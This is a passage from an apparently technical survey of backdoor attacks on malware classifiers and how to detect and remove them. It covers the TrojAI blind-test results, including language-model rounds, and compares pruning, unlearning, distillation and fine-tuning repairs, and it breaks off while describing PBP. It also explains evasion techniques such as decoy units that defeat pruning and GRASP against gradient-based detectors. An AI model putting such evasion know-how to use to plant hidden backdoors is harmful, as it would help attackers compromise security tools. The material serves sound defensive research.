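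One likely reason MNTD missed the family-targeted backdoor is that its inputs rarely contain both the trigger and the family's own pattern, which the backdoor needs. The attack MNTD did detect also used 40 times as much poison, so selectivity may not fully explain the difference in detection.

Backdoors in classifiers that take in raw bytes can also be hard to detect when many different byte sequences can activate them. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*, built such a backdoor, using a pattern in the network's internal values as the trigger. A search for one fixed pattern in the input would find little evidence of such a trigger. Neither of the two existing defences they tried reliably detected the backdoor or the triggered files.

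In all these studies, the same researchers planted the backdoors and ran the detector. They knew the trigger and the poisoning rate, and could keep adjusting the test until the result was clear. In a blind challenge, one group plants the backdoors and another runs the detector.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to include repair. Several research teams built detectors. A separate group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests and trained 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors. The tests assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier, much like the buyer of a malware classifier.

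Each round covered one kind of model. NIST normally divided the models into a public training set, a sealed test set and a second sealed set for checking whether a detector had been tuned too closely to the test set. The Android round, for example, had 120 models in each set. The teams never received the sealed models. They packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no internet connection. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours.

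For each model, the detector had to output the probability of a backdoor. NIST first ranked entries by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by never answering exactly 0 or 1. The programme later made AUC the main measure to put the emphasis back on telling backdoored models from clean ones.

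False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, which looks much like the effect of a backdoor. The organisers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model. The teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms.

### The security rounds beside the image rounds

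Three of the security rounds used clean-label poisoning, and the organisers chose the trigger features with SHAP, as Severi and colleagues had done:

- The PDF round used small networks that classify documents as harmless or malicious from 135 features. A trigger set between 3 and 30 of the most important ones, and the organisers kept only poisoned samples that they could turn back into valid PDF files.
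- The Android round used the Drebin apps and a simple neural network with a reduced feature set, which was 99% accurate. Triggers could contain only hardware and permission entries from the manifest.
- The network round used models that detect traffic between infected computers and the attackers who control them. The first 784 bytes of each session became a 28-by-28 image, one byte per pixel. The trigger had to stay in the part of a packet that carries content, so that the packet's header remained valid.

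The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for two types of detector in these rounds and in some of the image rounds. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. Some of its scores are identified only by round number, so the matching used here is inferred from the dates of the rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
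|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | not listed | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | not listed | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | not listed |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

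The teams reported these results themselves, and in some tables they did not specify whether the scores come from the sealed models. The label "trigger inversion" is also loose, because it covers results on game-playing agents from a method that, according to its developers, doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

The classifiers of PDF files and Android apps were at least as easy to check for backdoors as the image models. This is compatible with MNTD's failure on Jigsaw Puzzle, because these security rounds used explanation-guided triggers, which MNTD also detected fairly well. Reese and colleagues describe no family-targeted backdoors in these rounds, so the high scores are not evidence that the detectors would find one.

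Some explanation-guided triggers were harder to detect than others. While preparing the Android round, the organisers tested existing detectors on their models. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the Combined Greedy attack, which produces the blended triggers of Severi and colleagues. The organisers found other triggers more effective as attacks, which fits the earlier finding that blended triggers are better hidden but weaker.

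The network round was much harder for both types of detector. Weight analysis had a cross-entropy of 0.97 there, worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. It ranked models better than chance, but it often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities would have misled a buyer.

A fourth security round, in August 2024, used models that take the raw bytes of a malicious Windows program and identify its packer, the tool used to compress or disguise it. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes, which made a backdoored model more likely to output "upx", the name of a common packer. The task differs from the usual decision between harmless and malicious because all the files are malware and there are more than two classes. The round isn't among the 17 in which Reese and colleagues count trigger inversion as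 successful, and their weight-analysis tables cover only earlier rounds.

### Which detectors did best

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models became larger. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models, provided the team had enough clean and backdoored examples to learn from. Many malware classifiers are small networks, so judging by size alone, weight analysis suits them.

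The simplest form of weight analysis reduces each layer of a network to summary statistics, such as the mean, extremes and spread of its weights. A classifier then learns which values are typical of backdoored models. The choice of statistics matters a great deal. On the PDF models, one team's histograms of weights gave an AUC of 0.67 and a network trained on the raw weights gave 0.80, while another team's summary statistics gave 0.99.

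An attacker can also reorder a network's neurons without changing its behaviour, which disrupts any detector that relies on certain weights being in certain places. One team countered this by sorting each layer's weights by size. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. However, sorting discards each weight's original position, and on some image models it made the results worse.

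Model size probably explains part of the poor result on network traffic. Based on Reese and colleagues' totals, the average PDF model is about 0.2 megabytes, the average Android model about 8, and the average network-traffic model about 60. A backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes, while one in a small network requires noticeable changes to some weights. But the teams also had only 48 training models in the network-traffic round, compared with 120 in the other two, so the scores don't separate the effect of size from that of having fewer examples.

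The need for example models is a serious obstacle for a real buyer, who doesn't normally have 120 other malware classifiers of the same design, half of them with known backdoors. The buyer could train them, as MNTD requires, but would need suitable data and a good guess about the attack. Trigger inversion needs less, usually some clean samples and access to the model, although several TrojAI teams also trained a classifier to decide whether a recovered trigger was real.

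Methods that worked on one kind of data often failed on another until the teams substantially reworked them. TopoTrigger, an inversion method for images, favours triggers that form a single connected patch. This is sensible for a sticker on a traffic sign, but neighbouring positions in a list of app permissions have no special relationship. The general idea of inversion still applies to malware, but it may need different assumptions about what a trigger looks like.

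### What a sealed test can and cannot settle

In an ordinary study, researchers choose the attack, the models and often the alarm threshold, and they can leave out settings where their method does badly. In TrojAI, detectors had to run unattended on models their teams had never seen. Such blind testing gives some protection against overfitting, or tuning a method to the examples used to develop it, and can provide unusually strong evidence for a detector. BAIT, a method for language models, achieved a perfect AUC in one round, and the same program did so again on its first attempt after the organisers revised that round.

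Sealing the test models gives only partial protection. A team that submits twice a day and sees its score each time can gradually adapt its detector to the sealed models, so NIST kept a second sealed set. Teams could also learn from the public training models what kind of backdoor to expect. A high score is therefore evidence that a detector recognises new examples of a familiar attack, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one.

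The attackers in the challenge did not adapt to the detectors either. GRASP, an attack from separate research in the programme, shows how an attacker could. Gradient-based inversion finds triggers partly because a backdoored model's output changes only slowly when an input containing the trigger is slightly altered, which gives the search a broad target. GRASP makes the output more sensitive to these alterations. It evaded gradient-based detectors, and the backdoor still worked. For some specially constructed backdoors, cryptographic proofs rule out detection by any efficient test.

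About half of the TrojAI models had backdoors, but the proportion among models on the market is probably far lower. Reese and colleagues report that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories has not uncovered any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Suppose that one model in a thousand is backdoored, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will raise more than 50 false alarms for each real backdoor it finds. A buyer who sends every flagged model for repair will mostly repair clean ones, so it matters how much accuracy a clean model loses in repair.

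### The repair rounds

TrojAI held two rounds on repair, one for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models in October 2024. The organisers scored the entries by fidelity, which multiplies the proportion of the attack that the repair removed by the proportion of accuracy that it kept:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

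ASR is the attack success rate and Acc is the clean accuracy. Leaving a backdoored model unchanged scores 0, whereas the defense effectiveness rating of Nguyen and colleagues would give 0.5. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. The test sets contained both backdoored and clean models, so an entry also lost points for damaging clean ones.

Reese and colleagues compare a simple weight-pruning method with two versions of a method called PSMA on image classifiers. While the model is in use, PSMA compares the network's internal values for each new input with those for 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the values.

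| Method | Attack success after | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(Elsewhere in the same report, the last score is 0.94.) Pruning left the clean models with only 51% accuracy, so a buyer who pruned every model as a precaution would have ruined many good ones. PSMA did far better, but it isn't purification in the sense used for malware classifiers, because it leaves the original weights, including the backdoor, unchanged. The team also trained it on 288 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, which a typical buyer would not have.

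Another PSMA experiment tested the effect of poisoned samples in the trusted set. On a related set of image classifiers, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after correction with 300 clean reference images, and 25.7% of the time when five of the 300 were poisoned. When PSMA's training also included poisoned references, the rate fell to 19.8%. PSMA is a different technique from fine-tuning, but these results suggest that a few bad samples in a defender's trusted set can weaken a defence, and that preparing for them helps.

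Repair was much less successful on language models. The best entry that Reese and colleagues show had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attack still succeeded about 66% of the time. The averages in their results imply that 12 of the 21 test models were backdoored and nine were clean. An entry that changed nothing would have scored 1 on the clean models and 0 on the backdoored ones, or about 0.43 on average, so the best entry was only slightly better than no repair.

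Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the whole backdoor is gone. Neither round included a malware classifier, so the programme's blind tests in security cover detection but not repair.

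## Experiments on image models: how the repair methods work

Most repair methods that a defender could try on a malware classifier were first developed for image classifiers. Some delete units from the network. Others train it to ignore a reconstructed trigger, train it to match a cleaner copy of itself, or change how fine-tuning updates its weights.

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. The experiments also share a set of standard attacks. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on some training images, Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and Trojan uses a pattern designed to activate particular units. WaNet bends the image slightly, and IAB generates a different trigger for each image. These attacks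 usually also change the labels of the poisoned images, which an attacker who uploads files to a malware feed can't do.

### Pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studies networks in which some units stay idle on clean inputs and become active when the trigger is present. A unit is idle when its weighted input is negative, which makes its output zero. The defender runs trusted inputs through the network, records each unit's average output, and deletes units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the trusted inputs falls below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer.

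The experiments tested pruning on three backdoored networks: a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. When the defender stopped pruning after a 4% loss of accuracy, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

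An attacker who controls the training can evade pruning. The attacker first trains a clean network, deletes its idle units and retrains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to use the same units as ordinary recognition. The attacker then restores the deleted units as decoys, with biases low enough to keep them idle. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On the face recogniser, pruning reduced the attack success rate only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

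Fine-tuning works better against this attack. The shared units are active on clean inputs, so further training changes their weights. Fine-tuning can fail against an ordinary backdoor, because a unit that outputs zero for every trusted input has a gradient of zero and keeps the weights the attacker gave it. The weights of rare features in a malware classifier survive fine-tuning for the same reason. Fine-Pruning therefore deletes the idle units and then fine-tunes the rest. The table gives attack success rates.

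| Network | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Attack success rates for traffic signs stayed high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success.

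A dishonest vendor could plant decoys in a malware classifier, but someone who only poisons a feed could not. Blended triggers are a more likely problem for pruning, because the units that respond to them may also be active on clean files and so would not be removed.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for backdoor neurons by disturbing the network instead of its inputs. They multiplied each unit's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below one, choosing the factors that caused the most errors on clean images. Under the same disturbance, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although none contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the disturbance activating units that normally respond only to the trigger.

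Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide which units to delete. It solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on the trusted images, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $m$ holds one value between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ units. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful disturbance, $\delta$ and $\xi$, within the limit $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation lowers $m$ for the units through which the disturbance does its damage, while the first term keeps clean accuracy high. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. At the end, the defender deletes the units whose value is below a threshold, 0.2 in the main experiments, and leaves the remaining weights as they were.

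ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so the defender has few values to learn and needs little data. With 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ANP cut the attack success rate below 1% for five of six attacks and to about 4% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average.

The search for the disturbance needs careful settings. Against Blend, with a limit of $\epsilon = 0.4$, a quick one-step search left an attack success rate of 0.5%. A more thorough ten-step search left 31%, because so many units then looked suspicious that the method could not pick out the right ones. With a limit of 0.1, the thorough search worked and the quick one failed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate directly. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, since they found similar trends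 across attacks.

In a smaller experiment, Wu and Wang pruned a network that classifies handwritten digits. Deleting two units from a convolutional layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and kept accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 units from the same network's dense layer, in which every unit takes in all the outputs of the layer before, still left the attack success rate at 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%. Neural networks for EMBER or Drebin features consist mainly of dense layers, so this result suggests that ANP would reduce their accuracy more.

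In Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, the defender needs no trusted images at all. The method is called channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP). A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and a channel that detects a small trigger should have a large one. Zheng and colleagues bound the constant for channel $k$ of layer $l$ by

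$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the product, so the defender only has to compare the first factor. In a convolutional layer, the method estimates this factor from the filter's weights, arranged as a matrix. The defender then deletes every channel whose value lies more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean.

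To check that this finds the right channels, Zheng and colleagues introduced a measure of how much each channel contributes to the backdoor. This measure, the trigger-activated change, is the average difference between a channel's output with the trigger and without it, so only someone who knows the trigger can calculate it. Channels with a large trigger-activated change usually also had a high Lipschitz bound.

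With the threshold $u$ set to 3, CLP cut the average attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. The repair took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. But the best threshold depends on the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, another image network, and that value did not work on the other architectures.

The clean-label results are less encouraging for malware. After CLP, the clean-label attack succeeded about 3% of the time when the poisoning rate was 10%, but about 10% of the time when it was 1%. Zheng and colleagues found that this attack required the most careful choice of threshold, possibly because its backdoor channels had lower Lipschitz bounds than those in other attacks. Malware attacks are usually clean-label too, and many use poisoning rates of 1% or less.

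### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

With Neural Cleanse, the defender reconstructs a trigger first and then retrains the network to ignore it. I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines the search and the retraining in a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le r}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+v),\,y_i\big)$$

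The inner step looks for one change $v$, no larger than $r$, that causes as much error as possible when the defender adds it to all $n$ trusted samples. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network labels the changed samples correctly. The two steps alternate, so each search starts from a network that has already unlearned the previous change.

Ordinary adversarial training has a similar form but finds a separate change for each sample. A backdoor trigger works on many inputs, and sharing $v$ across samples makes the search favour changes that do the same. The most harmful $v$ depends on the current weights, so it changes as the weights are updated. I-BAU's weight update includes a term for this dependence, computed by implicit differentiation, which is where the "implicit" in the method's name comes from.

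The search doesn't compare classes or look for an outlier, so having only two classes poses no special difficulty. The defender of a malware classifier could simplify the search by using only malicious files, because those are the files the attacker wants classified as harmless.

The form of $v$ is harder to adapt. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the defender can improve $v$ in small steps. Drebin's features are yes-or-no, so no app can have 0.3 of a permission, and a network that has learned to resist such fractional changes may still respond to the real trigger.

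Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), a method from 2023, also trains the network against adversarial changes to its inputs in order to remove backdoor features.

### Distillation

In knowledge distillation, one network is trained to imitate another. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), introduced in 2021, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on trusted images, which may weaken the backdoor, and uses this copy as the teacher. The defender then trains the original network, the student, on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most strongly.

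If $F_c$ holds the outputs of channel $c$ at every position in the image, a layer's attention map is

$$A(F) = \sum_c |F_c|^p$$

where the power $p$ gives more weight to strong responses. The student minimises

$$L(f_S(x),\,y) + \beta \sum_l \left\lVert \frac{A(F_S^{(l)})}{\lVert A(F_S^{(l)})\rVert} - \frac{A(F_T^{(l)})}{\lVert A(F_T^{(l)})\rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, $l$ runs over the chosen layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the imitation. A layer in the student that responds strongly to the wrong part of an image therefore adds to the loss even when the final answer is correct, which gives training a signal that labels alone do not provide.

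Zheng and colleagues tested NAD alongside their own method. With 500 trusted images from CIFAR-10, NAD cut the average attack success rate to about 4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average over seven attacks was about 46% even with 1,000 images. NAD reduced the success rate of BadNets to below 1%, but left Trojan at 95% and WaNet at 88%.

The attention map makes little sense for a feature vector, because a dense layer gives one number per unit and has no positions to map. If the defender treats each unit as a channel, the sum over channels is a single number, and dividing it by its own magnitude always gives 1. The imitation term is then zero regardless of the student's activations. The defender could compare the two networks' outputs unit by unit, but that would be a different method, and these image experiments provide no evidence that it works.

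### Changed fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning is attractive to a defender because it needs only trusted samples and the usual training software, but its results are unreliable. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it left an average attack success rate of 36% on CIFAR-10 and hardly affected the Trojan attack. Larger training steps help but reduce accuracy on clean data. Wu and Wang found that doubling the step size cut the Blend attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 47% to 10%, but raised the average loss of clean accuracy across their six attacks from 3.5 to 7 percentage points.

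Fine-tuning on trusted samples can leave a backdoor in place, partly because the backdoored network already classifies those samples correctly. The loss is low from the start, so training changes little, and units that are inactive on these samples receive no updates. Min and colleagues, who introduced Feature Shift Tuning in 2023, found a further problem at low poisoning rates. A network trained on many poisoned samples tends to form internal features for the trigger that are separate from those for ordinary inputs, but when there are few poisoned samples, the two become entangled. Fine-tuning then preserves the shared features because they help to classify clean samples. According to Nguyen and colleagues, low poisoning rates are the more practical case for malware, but researchers have not tested fine-tuning enough at these rates.

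FT-SAM, also from 2023, replaces the usual training step with sharpness-aware minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}\; L(\theta+e)$$

At each step, the method finds the small change $e$ to the weights $\theta$ that most increases the loss on the trusted samples. It then calculates the gradient at $\theta + e$ and uses it to update $\theta$. Even if the loss at $\theta$ is close to zero, the loss at $\theta + e$ may be high, so the weights continue to change. Like ANP, the method uses a worst-case change to the network, but it retrains the weights rather than removing units.

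Feature Shift Tuning (FST) concentrates on the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. The defender resets this layer's weights $W$ to random values and then trains the whole network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta,W}(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\langle W,\,W_{\mathrm{old}}\rangle$$

while holding the length of $W$ fixed. The second term is the inner product of the new weights and the old ones. It is large when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes the layer away from its backdoored state. Without the fixed length, the network could lower the total simply by making $W$ ever longer. Because the last layer now reads the features differently, the earlier layers have to change their features to keep the trusted samples correct. The aim is that the trigger's old features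 no longer lead to the attacker's class.

FT-SAM and FST don't depend on the form of the input, and both can run on a network with dense layers. In that respect, they are easier to transfer to malware than the methods that use image positions or search for a change to the pixels. They still rely on trusted samples to identify what to change.

### Estimating the trigger's effect inside the network

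A method from November 2025 returns to the trigger-activated change and tries to estimate it without the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work with the outputs of the layer just before the last one. A trigger's effects on earlier layers all have to pass through these values to change the answer. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the values for trusted image $i$, and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. For each class, the method looks for the smallest shift $s$ that moves every trusted image into that class:

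$$s_k^* = \arg\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(s+\hat{x}_i)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i$$

This is a convex quadratic problem, with a bowl-shaped objective and linear constraints, so standard software can find its single best solution. Only the most demanding image matters for each rival class, which leaves one constraint per rival. The search involves only the last layer, whereas Neural Cleanse searches through a deep network and may return a poor solution. A solution is guaranteed to exist if the shift has more dimensions than there are rival classes and the constraints are linearly independent.

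The method next identifies the class the attacker chose. Backdoor training tends to bring that class's boundary closer to the clean images, so its shift should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues convert the shift lengths to standard scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 under six attacks, while no other class scored below −0.55. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48, so a cutoff of −2 separated the attacker's class from all the others.

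Finally, the defender fine-tunes the network on the trusted images and on shifted versions of the internal values they produce in it, using the correct labels for both. The network learns to give the right answer even after the change that the trigger is supposed to cause.

Iwahana and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% and gave the defender 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, it fell from 99.0% to 2.4%, and on TinyImageNet from 99.8% to 0.4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 percentage points respectively. The defense effectiveness rating was about 0.98 on all three datasets.

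They also ran several older methods on the same backdoored networks. The table gives averages over the six attacks, with ResNet-18 as the network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| ANP | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
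| CLP | 75.7% | 29.3% | 80.8% | 52.0% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| FST | 93.4% | 39.9% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

The new method had the highest rating on TinyImageNet, but FT-SAM rated slightly higher on CIFAR-10, as did SAU on GTSRB. The new method was more consistent. FT-SAM's average on GTSRB, for example, combines a complete failure against BadNets with almost perfect results against three other attacks. On a larger network, ResNet-50, the new method left an average attack success rate of 1.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.5% for FT-SAM, though FT-SAM kept slightly more accuracy.

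ANP and CLP did much worse here than in their original papers. Some of the settings were different, and so were the triggers, with BadNets using a picture of a sunflower in these tests. Part of CLP's poor average comes from WaNet, where pruning cut accuracy to 10% and the network gave every triggered image the attacker's label. Developers of a new method may also tune competing methods less carefully. Abad and colleagues likewise report that several defences performed substantially worse when retested under harder conditions.

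In another experiment, fine-tuning reversed the gains from pruning instead of adding to them. Iwahana and colleagues used their estimated shift to choose units for pruning, which cut BadNets' success rate on CIFAR-10 to 38%. When they then fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images, the rate went back up to 100%.

The amount of trusted data also had mixed effects. With 1% of the GTSRB training data, the method removed the backdoors completely but left the network only 70% accurate on average. On CIFAR-10, more trusted data made the method less effective against BadNets. Attack success rose from 3.5% with 1% of the data to 14.2% with 10%.

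### What the methods presuppose

Several properties are so common among image classifiers that researchers could assume them in a repair method without much comment. The table compares the main ones with those of malware classifiers that use EMBER or Drebin features.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Malware classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channels | NAD's attention maps; most tests of Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP | Neural networks mainly have dense layers |
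| Batch normalisation | Special versions of ANP and CLP | Nguyen and colleagues' networks have it; linear models and decision trees don't |
| Continuous inputs | I-BAU and SAU | Drebin features are yes-or-no, and many EMBER features are counts |
| Many classes | Class detection by Iwahana and colleagues; Neural Cleanse | Usually two |
| Small triggers | I-BAU's limit on $v$; the shortest shift of Iwahana and colleagues | Triggers may set dozens of features, some to extreme values |
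| One trigger for all inputs | I-BAU; Iwahana and colleagues | False for family-targeted backdoors |

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range during training, is the easiest of these to deal with. It cancels out the disturbance in ANP if the method multiplies a unit's weights and bias by the same factor, so Wu and Wang disturb the two values that set the scale and offset after normalisation. Neither ANP nor CLP needs batch normalisation, so one could apply the basic version of either method to a malware network without it. None of the methods in this section applies directly to decision trees, which have no units to prune and no gradients to follow.

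The number of classes affects the method of Iwahana and colleagues in two ways. With only two shift lengths, each lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the lower score is always −1 and can never reach the cutoff of −2. This is easy to get round, because the defender already knows that the attacker wants the label "harmless". The second effect is more serious. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the last layer's weights for "harmless" and "malicious". Only one constraint remains, and the solution is

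$$s_0^* = M\,\frac{w_0-w_1}{\lVert w_0-w_1\rVert^2}, \qquad M=\max_i\; (w_1-w_0)^\top\hat{x}_i$$

With two classes, the direction of the shift depends only on the last layer. The trusted files determine only its length, which depends on a single file, the one that the network most confidently classifies as malware. With many classes, the data also influence the direction, because they determine how much each rival class contributes. A two-class defender would therefore learn much less about the particular trigger. Fine-tuning against this shift might still remove a backdoor, because it makes the network more resistant to any push towards "harmless", but the results on images don't show that it would.

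A small trigger is also harder to define for malware features than for images. Pixels all use the same scale, so changes to them can be compared directly. EMBER's features include both file sizes and numbers of sections, and a limit that allows a normal change in one may allow an absurd change in the other. The defender can rescale the features first, but the rare values that Tian and colleagues used as triggers may still be far from those of ordinary files. A search limited to small changes would then miss the trigger, while a wider search might find changes that would disguise malware from any classifier.

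A family-targeted backdoor conflicts with the assumption that one trigger works on all inputs. I-BAU and the method of Iwahana and colleagues both search for a single change that affects the whole trusted set. That set may contain no samples from the family that a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger protects, in which case the search is unlikely to find the trigger. Pruning and modified fine-tuning don't make this assumption explicitly, but they also use the network's behaviour on trusted samples to decide what to change, except for CLP, which uses only the weights.

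## PBP: a purification method built for malware classifiers

Post-training backdoor purification (PBP), which Nguyen and colleagues designed for neural networks that read EMBER or Drebin features, combines two ideas from the image methods. Like pruning, it looks for the part of the network responsible for the backdoor, and like fine-tuning, it retrains the network on trusted samples. PBP marks about 5% of the network's weights as suspicious, adds random noise to all the weights, and then retrains the network while repeatedly reversing the updates to the marked weights. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger, look for an outlier among many classes or use positions in an image, so it avoids several of the problems that the image methods have with malware.

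### The shift behind the method

A unit's activation is the value it outputs for a given file. Nguyen and colleagues compared activations for malware with and without the trigger. In a clean network trained on Android apps, the two groups produced similar activations, and the attack success rate was 0.01%. In a backdoored network, the trigger moved the activations towards "harmless", and the success rate was 99.90%. The shift grows from layer to layer, because each layer takes in the shifted outputs of the layer before. PBP is therefore designed to produce a network whose activations for a piece of malware are the same with or without the trigger.

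This aim is hard to meet for the Windows files in EMBER. Explanation-guided triggers for these files use feature values that already indicate harmless software, so they also shift the activations of a clean network. A repair that fully met the aim would make the network more resistant to the trigger than a network trained without poisoned data.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a backdoor neuron as a unit whose removal drastically changes the network's answers on triggered files. To express this as a number, let $f_{-(l,k)}$ be the network without unit $k$ of layer $l$. The unit's sensitivity to the backdoor is then

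$$S_{l,k} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f_{-(l,k)}(\varphi(x)),\,0\big) - L\big(f(\varphi(x)),\,0\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over malware and, as before, $\varphi(x)$ is the file with the trigger and 0 the label "harmless". A large positive $S_{l,k}$ means that removing the unit takes the network away from that label, so the unit is a backdoor neuron.

This measure can miss a backdoor that several units share. Suppose a file has a malware score of 4 without the trigger, any score below 0 means "harmless", and two units each subtract 6 when the trigger is present. The triggered file then scores −8. Removing either unit alone raises the score only to −2, so the file still passes as harmless. With cross-entropy loss, each unit's sensitivity is only about 0.13, while removing both raises the loss by about 4. Such sharing may be common in dense layers, which would help explain why Wu and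 Wang found those layers harder to prune.

A defender can't compute the sensitivity without the trigger, so PBP first tries to find the relevant weights another way.

### Phase one: marking the weights

The defender creates a new network with the same layers as the suspect one, gives it random weights, and trains it on the fine-tuning set with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{re}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{align}}$$

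The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The second is the alignment loss,

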